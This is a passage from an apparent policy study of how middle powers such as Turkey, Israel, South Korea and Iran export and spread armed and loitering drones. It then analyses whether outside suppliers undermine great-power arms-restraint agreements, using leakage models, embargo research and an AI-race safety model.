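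The column on arms exports does separate the early adopters from the other three states. Israel, South Korea and Turkey all had firms selling weapons abroad before the weapons discussed here appeared, and South Korea had sold howitzers to Turkey in 2001. Taiwan's firms have trouble finding customers because few governments want to anger Beijing. Greece's state-owned arms companies spent years in financial difficulty. Japan banned nearly all arms exports from 1976 to 2014. It had the technology, since Yamaha was selling uncrewed helicopters to spray Japanese rice fields by the end of the 1980s, but no Japanese company could hope to sell an armed version abroad.

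The pacifism behind Japan's export ban also made the public and the armed forces wary of new weapons, and either the ban or that wariness could have been enough to keep Japan from fielding an armed drone. The argument from exports may also be circular for Israel, since drones are one of the reasons its arms industry exports so much.

Exports cannot fully explain early adoption, because Sweden sells fighter jets and missiles around the world but did not lead in any of these weapons. It had no war in which to use them. South Africa and Iran both built surveillance drones in the 1980s, before either had much of an export business. South Africa was fighting in Angola under a UN arms embargo, and Iran was at war with Iraq and cut off from its American suppliers. A state may therefore adopt such weapons early either because it has to fight a war with whatever it can make or because its companies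 can find customers abroad. Both reasons applied to Turkey by the time the TB2 appeared and, more or less, to Israel with the Harpy. South Korea had the companies but not the war, which may be why its guns influenced so few other states. Iran is only a borderline middle power, but South Africa supports the war explanation without it.

The evidence for these explanations is thin. With six states and seven proposed causes, some combination was bound to fit, and the three early states were chosen because they were early. The cases are also not independent, since South Korea and Turkey both bought Israel's Harpy. Of the seven causes, having firms that can sell abroad fits the cases best, and regular fighting, which was not on the original list, fits nearly as well. Suppliers' refusal to sell probably encourages early adoption in states that already have an arms industry. A shortage of soldiers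 seems to be a cause of what South Korea is doing now. The evidence for prestige and for close ties between firms and the army is weak, and nobody seems to have compared the strength of rival military services across these countries.

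## How the weapons spread: exports, joint production and copying

Israel, South Korea and Turkey sell a lot of weapons for their size, but far fewer than the United States. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, SIPRI, 2026) puts Israel's share of world exports of major arms in 2021–25 at 4.4 per cent, South Korea's at 3.0 and Turkey's at 1.8. Their combined share is slightly smaller than France's, and the United States has 42 per cent. Turkey's exports grew fastest of the three, by 122 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, though from a small base.

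The governments' defense export totals are not comparable, because Israel counts the contracts it signs and Turkey counts the goods it ships. Israel signed contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that South Korea's total that year was $15.4 billion, below its 2022 peak of $17.3 billion. Turkey exported about $10 billion in 2025 and $11.85 billion in the twelve months to November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*.

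Drones make up a minority of these sales. They were 4 per cent of Israel's contracts in 2025, or roughly $770 million. In 2022 they were about a quarter of $12.5 billion, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), so a few big orders can change the share sharply from year to year. South Korea mostly sells howitzers, tanks and air-defence missiles. Turkey's trade minister put the country's 2025 drone exports at $2.1 billion, well behind missiles and munitions at $3.7 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026). Baykar alone reports $2.2 billion of exports for that year, 88 per cent of its revenue and more than the minister's figure for the whole country (Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar maintains leadership in global UCAV exports* (2026)). The company probably includes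 munitions, training and spare parts that the ministry puts in other categories.

### Counting drone sales

CNAS found that Turkey, China and the United States had made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of those sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. News reports often present Turkey's figure as its share of the world market for armed drones. However, CNAS counted deals, not aircraft, and its total leaves out other countries' sales and the drones that American and Chinese forces buy at home. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier* gave the figures correctly, but presented them as showing that Turkey was the largest supplier of drones of every kind. Großwald's *Turkey solved the production-and-export problem* said that Turkey supplies about 65 per cent of the armed drones in use worldwide.

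SIPRI's database of arms transfers produces a very different ranking. It records 294 transfers of military drones between 2001 and 2023, of which Israel made 34 per cent, the United States 28, Turkey 14, China 13 and Iran 4. The table compares SIPRI's count with CNAS's figures, some of which come from JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*.

| Deals counted | Turkey | China | United States | Israel | Iran |
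|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones, three sellers only, 2018–2023 (CNAS) | about 45 | about 18 | about 6 | left out | left out |
| Armed drones, 1995–2023 (CNAS) | 47 | 34 | 12 | not given | 8 |
| Larger drones, armed or not, 2001–2023 (SIPRI data) | 42 | 39 | 82 | 101 | 11 |
| Loitering munitions, 1995–2023 (CNAS) | not given | not given | 6 | 22 | 17 |

Turkey's position depends mainly on the years counted, because nearly all of its sales came after 2018. For Israel, the main question is which drones count as armed. It has exported surveillance drones for decades, and *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (Drone Wars UK, 2026) notes that it never officially admits its large drones can carry weapons, so any list of armed sales probably understates Israel's. The total number of deals also varies with the definition. *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on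 Drone Proliferation* (Campbell, 2024) describes a dataset of 633 transfers of military drones of every size since 1995, including gifts, leases and resales.

CNAS's figure for Turkey is a fair guide to the recent spread of large armed drones. Drone Wars UK's count supports it, with 21 of the 28 operators that acquired such drones in the past five years importing them from Turkey. The number of operators rose from 20 at the start of 2021 to 43 at the end of 2023, then more slowly to 54 by November 2026. Drone Wars UK suggests that growth may have slowed because Baykar is struggling to build and maintain so many drones, because most states able to buy them have done so, or because governments are waiting to see what cheaper one-way attack drones can do. At least two customers seem unable to pay for the drones they ordered.

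Those cheaper drones hardly appear in the SIPRI-based figures, which exclude loitering munitions and the smallest drones, for which reliable sales data do not exist. According to *Skydagger* (Δημητράτος, 2026), the Turkish firm of that name has delivered 75,000 small attack drones to 30 countries since 2024. That would be far more than all the TB2s ever built. Newer SIPRI data change the ranking again, with the United States and Iran making 86 per cent of military drone exports in the past few years, mostly to Ukraine and Russia, according to *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Yet Iran has only 0.3 per cent of world exports of major arms, a measure that gives a cheap expendable drone very little weight.

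### Why states sell

SIPRI long ago sorted arms exporters into three kinds. A *hegemonic* exporter sells to gain influence over its buyers. An *industrial* exporter sells to make money and keep its factories busy, and cares little about what the buyer does next. A *restrictive* exporter sells only where it thinks the weapons will help keep the region stable, in practice mostly to allies.

Governments seldom give their reasons for a sale, so one has to infer them from the two countries' other agreements. The evidence covers the 275 drone deals that the United States, Israel, China, Turkey and Iran made from 2001 to 2023. It shows whether, within three years of each deal, the seller also provided radars, crewed aircraft, jamming equipment, counter-drone systems or training, or took part in joint flying or joint investment with the buyer.

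Turkey and China look hegemonic. Turkey sold jamming equipment alongside 83 per cent of its drone deals and counter-drone systems alongside all of them. For China, the figures were 51 and 85 per cent. Iran resembles them more loosely, though there are only 11 deals to judge by. Israel looks industrial because it agreed to joint investment in 36 per cent of its deals but hardly ever offered training. The United States looks restrictive because nearly half its deals were with NATO allies and it agreed to joint investment in only 2 per cent.

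The labels fit some suppliers better than others. Joint investment is supposed to be typical of an industrial exporter, but Turkey agreed to it in 38 per cent of its deals, slightly more often than Israel. Turkey may want both money and influence. The United States sold crewed aircraft to the same buyer after about 60 per cent of its drone deals, and few purchases bind a country to its supplier as tightly as a fighter jet. It is restrictive only in its choice of customers. The data on training are also doubtful because they come from searches of news reports. In these data, Turkey appears to offer training in only 24 per cent of deals, although nobody can fly a TB2 without it.

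The figures also don't establish that the drones created the influence, since a government already moving closer to Ankara would have bought more Turkish equipment anyway.

### How a sale ties the buyer in

A drone needs munitions, spare parts and trained crews throughout its service life. Crisis Group says that only Turkish companies make the small guided munitions that some Turkish drones carry, and that customers also rely on Turkey to maintain the cameras and upgrade the software. Crews who have learned one control system find it easier to stay with the same maker.

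These extras can cost more than the aircraft. In 2021 Morocco agreed to pay $70 million for thirteen TB2s, a little over $5 million each. Poland's deal the same year, with missiles and training, came to about $11 million per drone. In 2024 Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six, with weapons, maintenance and training, or nearly $16 million each, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Prices have risen since 2021 and the packages differ, but Morocco probably still had to buy many of the extras separately.

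Joint production ties the buyer more closely to the seller, because once a factory is running, the buyer's own workers and politicians have a reason to keep the relationship going. In May 2026 Turkey announced a contract to build its Anka drones in Kazakhstan. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2021 to produce another Turkish drone under licence, and its 2023 order from Baykar includes technology transfer, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reported. Israel often works through a local company that sells the drone under its own name. South Korea also has heavier weapons produced in buyers' countries. Asia News Network's *From ashes of war to arsenal of world* describes production lines for Korean howitzers in Romania and Korean rockets in Poland.

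Turkey also has a more direct hold over its customers. Officials at its procurement agency have said that exported drones carry GPS trackers and a "kill switch" that prevents anyone from using them against Turkey.

Such ties can hold even after a buyer finds a second supplier, as Pakistan did. It bought 113 Chinese drones between 2011 and 2019 and had to keep buying Chinese missiles for some of them, although the missiles often failed. It turned to Turkey for TB2s in 2021 and bought the larger Akıncı a year later. But George and colleagues found that China still supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's major arms in 2021–25, and Turkey only 7 per cent.

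Richer buyers depend less on any one seller. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which first bought Chinese armed drones, moved towards Turkish ones as their relations with Ankara improved. In May 2026 Baykar agreed to fit its drones with guided weapons from EDGE, an Emirati company, which will weaken Turkey's control over the supply of munitions for them. Through joint production, buyers can also learn in time to do without the seller. Pakistan used what it learned from China to develop its own armed drone.

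### Africa's purchases

African governments have bought drones from all the main suppliers, so the continent is a good place to compare those suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a dataset of 1,959 military drones that 34 African countries have acquired since 1980, more than half of them in 2020 or later. CNAS counted about two transfers a year to Africa up to 2019 and nearly 13 a year after that. The Africa Center's *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (2025) attributes the surge to low prices, growing availability and the chance to watch and strike an enemy at little risk.

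China supplied 587 of the drones, Israel 325, Turkey 291 and the United States 247. Israel's total is misleading because more than half of its drones went to Morocco. Most of the American drones were supplied before 2020, with only 29 since. Turkey stands out for how widely it has sold a single model, with 143 TB2s going to eleven countries.

Niger chose Turkish armed drones while its government was still a French ally. It had them by March 2023, according to an earlier Drone Wars UK update, and the coup that led to the French departure came that July. Price and quick delivery may explain the purchase better than diplomacy does. Small Wars Journal presents the same drones as a sign of political realignment in the Sahel, where Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French troops and turned to Turkish suppliers, but Niger's purchase came before its break with France.

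Governments at war seem to acquire whatever weapons they can get. Ethiopia acquired 136 drones of 21 types from China, Turkey, Iran, Russia and Serbia. Such a mixed fleet is expensive to run because each type needs its own parts and training, but Ethiopia needed drones quickly for its war in Tigray.

Sellers are not always consistent either. Turkish drones helped to drive Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli in 2020. In April 2026 Reuters reported what experts thought were Chinese drones and Turkish TB2s at one of his air bases, and in August satellite images showed two Turkish Akıncıs in eastern Libya. Contractors probably fly them, because Haftar's forces are not known to have the skills. Turkey's earlier opposition to Haftar did not keep its drones out of his territory, whoever arranged the delivery.

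Human rights groups and local media have documented serious civilian casualties from drone strikes by 11 of the 17 African states that operate large armed drones. In April 2026 a Nigerian strike near the village of Jilli killed at least 100 civilians, according to local and human rights organisations. If suppliers have leverage over their buyers, deaths like these should prompt them to use it. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch described civilian deaths from TB2 strikes in Burkina Faso, and three months later the press reported that the country had also received at least two Akıncıs. Turkey may have agreed to the sale before the report appeared, but the deaths did not stop the delivery.

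Some African states are beginning to make their own drones. The dataset lists nine with domestic production, led by South Africa with 94 drones and Nigeria with 36. Those numbers are small, and local assembly can still depend on imported engines and cameras.

### Iran and Ukraine as suppliers

Iran sells to buyers that other exporters avoid. Russia took 73 per cent of Iran's major arms exports in 2021–25, Venezuela 17 per cent and the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, 9 per cent. Iran has also supplied Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and its Mohajer-6 armed drones have appeared in the wars in Ethiopia and Sudan. In a 2026 chapter on drones in the Middle East, the London institute IISS describes Iran and Israel as early movers and Israel as the region's most advanced maker.

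Iran agreed to operate drones jointly with the buyer in three of its eleven deals, with partners such as Syria and Hezbollah. That rate, 27 per cent, is higher than any other supplier's, though it is based on few deals. The arrangement gave Iran influence over wars that it was not openly fighting.

So far, Ukraine has influenced others more by example than by sales. Its share of major arms exports fell from 1.0 per cent in 2016–20 to 0.3 per cent in 2021–25, because its own army needed the weapons its factories made. In the same years it became the world's largest arms importer. It began to reopen exports only in late 2025, starting with weapons it could make in surplus. Its weapons can also spread through joint production. Britain announced in September 2025 that it would mass-produce a Ukrainian-designed interceptor drone, which would go to Ukraine's own defence first.

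If the war ends, Ukraine will probably have many drone factories and far fewer orders from its own army. Its firms could then become serious competitors to Turkey's, and they would have more recent combat experience to advertise. But buyers may hesitate to depend on a country that could be at war again.

### Great powers as copiers

Great powers were learning from Israeli drones long before the war in Ukraine. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia bought Israeli surveillance drones and began assembling one model under licence as the Forpost, and it later developed an armed version. China bought Israel's Harpy in the 1990s and in 2017 displayed the ASN-301, a radar-hunting munition that closely resembles it. That both countries bought a middle power's design before building something very like it is much stronger evidence of influence than timing alone. But both had the engineers to develop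 their own, so neither case shows that they would otherwise have gone without such weapons.

The best-known copy began with Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that flies to coordinates its crew enter before launch and explodes there. Russia started firing Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, then arranged with Iran to build them at a plant in Tatarstan as the Geran-2. By 2025, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making more than 2,000 a month. Russian engineers have changed the design and replaced many Iranian parts, so Russia depends on Iran much less than in 2022. Iran gained money and a powerful partner from the deal, but gave up most of its leverage over its biggest customer.

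The United States reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136 drone to design the low-cost uncrewed combat attack system (LUCAS), and the Pentagon took it through procurement in eighteen months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. LUCAS reached US forces in the Middle East in December 2025, and they first used it in the opening strikes on Iran in February 2026.

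LUCAS is good evidence that Iran influenced what the United States built, but weaker evidence that Iran's example prompted the United States to build it. American officials blamed Iran for the drone and missile attack that crippled Saudi oil plants in September 2019, so Washington knew by then what cheap one-way drones could do. Work on LUCAS apparently started around mid-2024, nearly two years after Russia began launching Shaheds in large numbers. CFR attributes the spread of this kind of warfare to the lessons of Ukraine.

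The wider American push for drones also seems to have been driven more by the war in Ukraine and adversaries' drone production than by Turkey, Israel or South Korea. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order on "drone dominance". It came only five days after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, too soon for that raid to have been the main cause. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces in a memorandum to buy small drones faster and treat them as expendable. He based his case on the share of casualties that drones were causing in Ukraine and the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries make each year, not on Turkey, Israel or South Korea. By mid-2026 the programme was seeking about 60,000 one-way attack drones for $450 million, or about $7,500 each, in its third phase alone, according to Public Spend Forum's *Drone & Autonomy Market Insights*.

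The older middle-power examples had some effect. Campbell, quoted by JNS, dates serious international interest in loitering munitions to Azerbaijan's success with them in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. But American special forces were using the Switchblade, a small loitering munition, in Afghanistan years earlier, and the Pentagon ordered such weapons by the tens of thousands only after watching a later war in which both sides launched huge numbers of them every month.

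How much middle powers contributed to the spread of these weapons depends on whether Ukraine and Iran, both borderline cases, count as middle powers. If they do, middle powers supplied the design of the Shahed and much of the demonstration that persuaded Washington. Otherwise, the evidence is limited to Israeli designs that Russia and China copied and a general interest in drones after 2020. Even if both countries count, scale mattered as much as the example, and the scale came from Russia's invasion.

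### How many of these weapons are autonomous

Very few of the exported weapons attack without a further human decision. None of the counts sorts sales by autonomy, but they allow a rough upper limit on the share. Loitering munitions from the four largest sellers, Israel, Iran, the United States and Poland, make up 49 of the 633 transfers CNAS counted, about 8 per cent. Nearly all the rest are drones that a crew flies or that only carry cameras.

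Most of those 49 are not autonomous either. Operators choose the targets of the Harop and the SkyStriker, and a Shahed flies to a location chosen in advance. The exports with a known autonomous mode are mainly Israel's Harpy, with five known or suspected buyers, South Korea's Super aEgis II, with two, and Turkey's Kargu. In January 2026 STM announced a sale of Kargus to an unnamed member of both the EU and NATO. STM discloses little about its customers, so the Kargu could have the most buyers of the three. All three have spread far less widely than automatic air defences.

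The proportion is probably rising. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that humans still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones. Jamming has since given both sides a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes a shift towards more autonomous designs that combine several roles. Some of this shift needs only new software, which a seller can add to a drone it delivered years earlier. Counts of transfers would not record such an upgrade.

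## The argument that outside suppliers undo restraint between rivals

If Washington and Beijing agreed not to sell a weapon and Ankara sold it anyway, the two great powers would lose sales and influence, and the buyers would still get the weapon. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) come close to an extreme version of this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect widespread sales of autonomous weapons, call the weapons' global availability inevitable, and advise governments against "futile" restrictions on AI hardware and software.

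The argument has five premises:

1. Middle powers can make the restricted capability without parts from the great powers.
2. They want to sell it to buyers whom the great powers would refuse.
3. They sell enough of it to make restraint costly.
4. The great powers cannot or will not bring these suppliers into the agreement by pressure, payment or membership.
5. Great powers that face such costs loosen the agreement or leave it.

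The argument holds only if all five do. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. The real odds may be better because they are not fully independent. For example, a supplier with large sales is also harder to buy out. But evidence that Turkey sells a lot of drones supports only part of the argument.

### Making the weapon and choosing the buyers

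The best evidence that a middle power can manage without foreign parts comes from Turkey, where Aselsan replaced the TB2's Canadian camera with its own. But Canada is not a great power, and a processor is much harder to replace than a camera. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that a handful of countries have historically dominated the expertise, data and chip-making that autonomous weapons depend on, and note that Russia's Lancet loitering munition tracks its targets with a small computer from the American company Nvidia. If Russia relies on an American chip, most middle powers probably do too.

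That dependence helps the United States only if it can withhold the part. Nvidia sells the computer in the Lancet to robot makers and hobbyists around the world, and Russia obtained it anyway. Jet engines are easier to control because few companies make them and each sale can be traced. Middle powers are therefore much closer to independence in cheap munitions than in uncrewed fighters.

Iran plainly wants to sell to buyers the United States would refuse, since it arms the Houthis and Hezbollah. Turkey's case is less clear. It has sold drones to Burkina Faso, but also to Poland and Croatia, American allies that could have bought American drones. Turkey's sales undermine an agreement between great powers only when those powers would have refused the buyer, and nobody seems to have sorted Turkey's deals that way. Every supplier also refuses some buyers. Israel will not arm its enemies, and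 Turkey reportedly builds a kill switch into its exports in case a customer becomes an enemy.

### A worked example of leakage

Suppose a great power agrees to withhold 100 armed drones from sale. It gains 1 unit of security for each drone that stays out of the market and loses 0.4 units in sales and influence for each drone it withholds. If nobody else sells, it gains 100 units and loses 40, so restraint gives it a net gain of 60 units.

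Now suppose that outside suppliers make some of the sales instead. Leakage, written L, is the share of the withheld sales that they make. The great power still loses 40, but it gains only from the drones that nobody supplied:

net gain = 100(1 − L) − 40

With leakage of 0.3, the net gain falls to 30. At 0.6 it is zero, and at 0.9 the great power is 30 units worse off than if it had sold the drones itself. Restraint therefore benefits the great power only when leakage is below 0.6. Withholding 1,000 drones would not change that threshold, because the gains and losses would both grow tenfold. The threshold depends on how much the great power loses by withholding a drone compared with how much it gains by keeping that drone off the market, and on what the replacements are like.

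| Assumption | Net gain | Restraint pays while L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100(1 − L) − 40 | 0.6 |
| Each withheld sale costs only 0.1 | 100(1 − L) − 10 | 0.9 |
| Each withheld sale costs 0.8 | 100(1 − L) − 80 | 0.2 |
| Replacement drones do half the harm | 100(1 − 0.5L) − 40 | Any level |
| Each replacement sale also costs the great power 0.3, because its rival gains the influence | 100(1 − L) − 40 − 30L | About 0.46 |

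Restraint is worthwhile even when outside suppliers replace every sale, if the replacements are much worse than the originals. When the outside supplier is a rival, it takes less replacement to make restraint not worthwhile. The argument that outside suppliers undo restraint is therefore weaker when a buyer turns to a friendly middle power than when it turns to the other side in a great-power contest.

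### How easily buyers switch

American officials have often assumed that leakage is close to 1. When Congress voted in 2019 to halt weapons deliveries to the Saudis and Emiratis, the Trump administration objected that other countries would simply sell to them instead, according to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023). *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), a brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest reply. It begins with why buyers find it hard to switch suppliers. They depend on their current supplier for parts and training, and a new aircraft may not work with the equipment they already have. A buyer that offends its old supplier may also lose the parts that keep its existing fleet flying.

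Pakistan bought more arms from China whenever the United States suspended sales, but during the Cold War China supplied mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Pakistan kept making concessions to the United States to keep its American F-16 fighters in service. When Turkey could not buy American arms, it mostly turned to other NATO members, and several of them coordinated their own suspensions after its operations against Kurdish groups in Syria. Turkey also bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme for doing so. Even then, Turkey did not activate the missiles, for fear of losing Western aircraft.

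These cases are mostly about fighter jets and the networks around them. A government buying its first armed drone has no old fleet to protect, which may be why so many African states could buy from Turkey so quickly. The Stimson Center itself distinguishes advanced aircraft from small arms, which factories all over the world can make. Loitering munitions and small drones are closer to small arms, so leakage is probably high for them.

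The brief also exposes a tension in the claim that someone else will sell. A supplier gains influence over a buyer because the buyer cannot easily go elsewhere. If buyers can switch easily, the supplier had little influence to lose, and it loses less by withholding the sale than it feared. In the worked example, a leakage rate near 1 would then go with a cost nearer 0.1 than 0.4. That lower cost would let an agreement survive leakage of about 0.8, but restraint would still fail if outsiders replaced every sale, because the great power would gain nothing from it.

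### What embargoes suggest about real leakage

Nobody has measured leakage from an agreement on autonomous weapons, but researchers have studied arms embargoes at length. In *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, Klomp (2025) combined more than 150 earlier estimates and found that, on average, embargoes reduced arms transfers only weakly. But comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by several countries substantially reduced transfers of major weapons, especially in the first year.

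The Institute for Economics and Peace's website, Vision of Humanity, published an analysis of small-arms trade between 9,275 pairs of countries and territories from 1990 to 2017. Embargoes reduced the target's imports by 33 per cent. European Union embargoes reduced trade by 37 per cent, but United Nations embargoes, which bind the most states, had no effect. This does not fit easily with Klomp's result for mandatory embargoes. Perhaps a rule that binds every state does little if no one enforces it, or perhaps small arms are easier than other weapons to get elsewhere.

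The leakage behind a one-third fall in imports depends on how much of the target's supply came from the embargoing states. If they had supplied all its weapons, outsiders must have replaced about two thirds of them, so L would be 0.67, just above the break-even point in the example, and the agreement would be failing. If they had supplied only half, they withheld 50 weapons in every 100 and imports fell by 33, so outsiders replaced 17. L would then be 0.34, and the agreement would be succeeding.

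Weapons may also arrive through a neighbour. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that arms imports rise systematically in countries neighbouring conflict states under embargo, and they think exporters are shifting the trade across the border. The small-arms analysis found no such rise. The results may differ because of the type of weapon or the choice of countries, but if Bove and Böhmelt are right, statistics on the target's own imports understate leakage.

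Leakage is also likely to grow. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, argue that when buyers can develop their own weapons, export controls can increase their incentive to do so. The American embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978, for example, caused severe shortages and spurred Turkish investment in arms production that continued after the embargo ended. According to the Stimson Center, Turkey has cut the share of defence equipment it buys abroad from 70 to 30 per cent in the decades since. It now sells drones to other countries.

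Suppose leakage in the worked example starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 a year. The great power gains 40 units in the first year, then 30, 20 and 10. It breaks even in the fifth year and loses after that. The total gain of 100 units may be worth having if the great power uses the time to negotiate something better, but the new supplier would remain after the agreement ended.

### Bringing suppliers in

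Pressure can work on suppliers that depend on a great power. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar aircraft to China because the United States objected. Turkey also depends on the United States but has been more willing to defy it, and Iran has little American trade left to lose.

A great power could also pay a supplier to hold back, but it is hard to make either side's promise believable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies this problem in a race between a leader and a laggard. If the leader pays in one lump, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

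The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follows a similar logic, offering help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo the bomb. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons and nine that have done so. They grant that American protection of allies also helped keep that number low, and that critics think civilian assistance has spread weapons technology. They find that when the prize for winning is large, a deal avoids a race only if the gap between the competitors is neither too large nor too small.

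Paying for restraint may be easier to arrange with an arms exporter than with a country in an arms race. A company with a working drone factory can resume sales within months, so a government that stopped paying could soon see exports return. But that threat lasts only while the factory stays open, and somebody would have to buy what it makes. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The Arms Trade and Arms Control*, modelled a different use of money, a cartel of suppliers that taxes arms exports and gives the proceeds to the recipient countries. Such a cartel needs the number of suppliers to be small, and many more countries can make drones now than in 1995.

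According to *Crunch Time for Control of Advanced Arms Exports*, in Issues in Science and Technology, several suppliers have said that they will not support any restraint until they have a more equal share of the arms market. A newcomer can reasonably object to a freeze that preserves the lead of the states proposing it. To win its consent, the established sellers would have to give it a larger share of a smaller trade. This is the strongest reason to think that suppliers will stay outside an agreement, but it doesn't show that they can't be brought in.

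### Whether great powers leave because of leakage

In the 1950s, outside supply did end an agreement on arms sales to the Middle East. In May 1950 the United States, Britain and France issued the *Tripartite Declaration Regarding the Armistice Borders* (1950), which accepted that Israel and the Arab states needed some arms for internal security and self-defence. Two years later the three governments set up a committee to coordinate their sales. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tripartite Declaration (1950)*, the committee worked reasonably well for more than three years, despite fierce competition between Britain and France. In September 1955 Egypt agreed to buy $250 million of modern weapons from the Soviet bloc through Czechoslovakia, which made the Western effort irrelevant. By 1956 France was arming Israel heavily.

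The case includes every step in the argument, from the outside seller to the abandoned restraint. But the seller was acting for the Soviet Union, a great power that the agreement had left out. The case provides no evidence that a middle power selling on its own account would have had the same effect. Britain and France had also withheld arms mainly when a buyer threatened their own regional interests, so the agreement had required little of them.

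It is hard to tell whether a power leaves an agreement because outside suppliers are selling what the agreement restricts. A government that wants to sell has an incentive to blame other sellers, as the Trump administration did in 2019. Better evidence would be a case in which a great power lost sales to a middle power, complained about it and only then loosened its rules. The natural place to look for such a case is the record of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which limits exports of missiles and large drones.

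### Agreements not to sell, not to build and not to use

Exports most directly undermine agreements not to sell, because each sale by an outsider replaces one that a member gave up. The leakage formula applies to these agreements almost unchanged.

In an agreement not to build, the rivals' main aim is to limit each other. Suppose that each of two great powers values the other's restraint at 80 units, on top of what it gains by keeping drones away from third parties, and that either would lose those 80 units by leaving, because the other would leave too. The net gain becomes:

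80 + 100(1 − L) − 40

Even if outsiders replace every sale (L = 1), each power is still 40 units better off inside the agreement, so with these numbers leakage to third parties cannot destroy it.

Outside suppliers can still damage the agreement by selling to one of the rivals, as Iran did when it supplied Russia with Shahed drones. If secret purchases or the fear of them eliminated more than half of the 80 units, a power facing full leakage would do better to leave. A rule against building therefore has to cover buying as well. Outside countries can also damage the agreement without exporting anything, by arming themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in 2019 and blamed a Russian violation, but American officials also complained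 that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people, also addresses concern about third parties. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, partly to assure both countries that nobody else is advancing towards such a system.

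An agreement not to use a weapon can survive considerable exports of that weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession or sale. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, after foreign companies had sold it equipment and ingredients, and the great powers did not start using gas in response, though they also had little need of it. Autonomous weapons would put more strain on such an agreement, because a crew that must approve each shot may lose to one that need not. The pressure to break the agreement would come when a party's soldiers faced an exported weapon running in its autonomous mode, not when the weapon was sold. Breaches would also be difficult to prove, as the unresolved case of the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which mainly concern what armies may use, face this problem of proof no matter who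 exports the weapons.

### The race to the precipice

Formal models of technology races instead describe how much risk competitors take when each wants to be first. Later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with advanced AI in mind.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

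If a team succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. With an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but it runs a greater risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which makes skill matter more relative to haste.

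They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
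| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because they have less reason to gamble than a team that knows it is behind or that a rival is close. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, at either level of enmity. But Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

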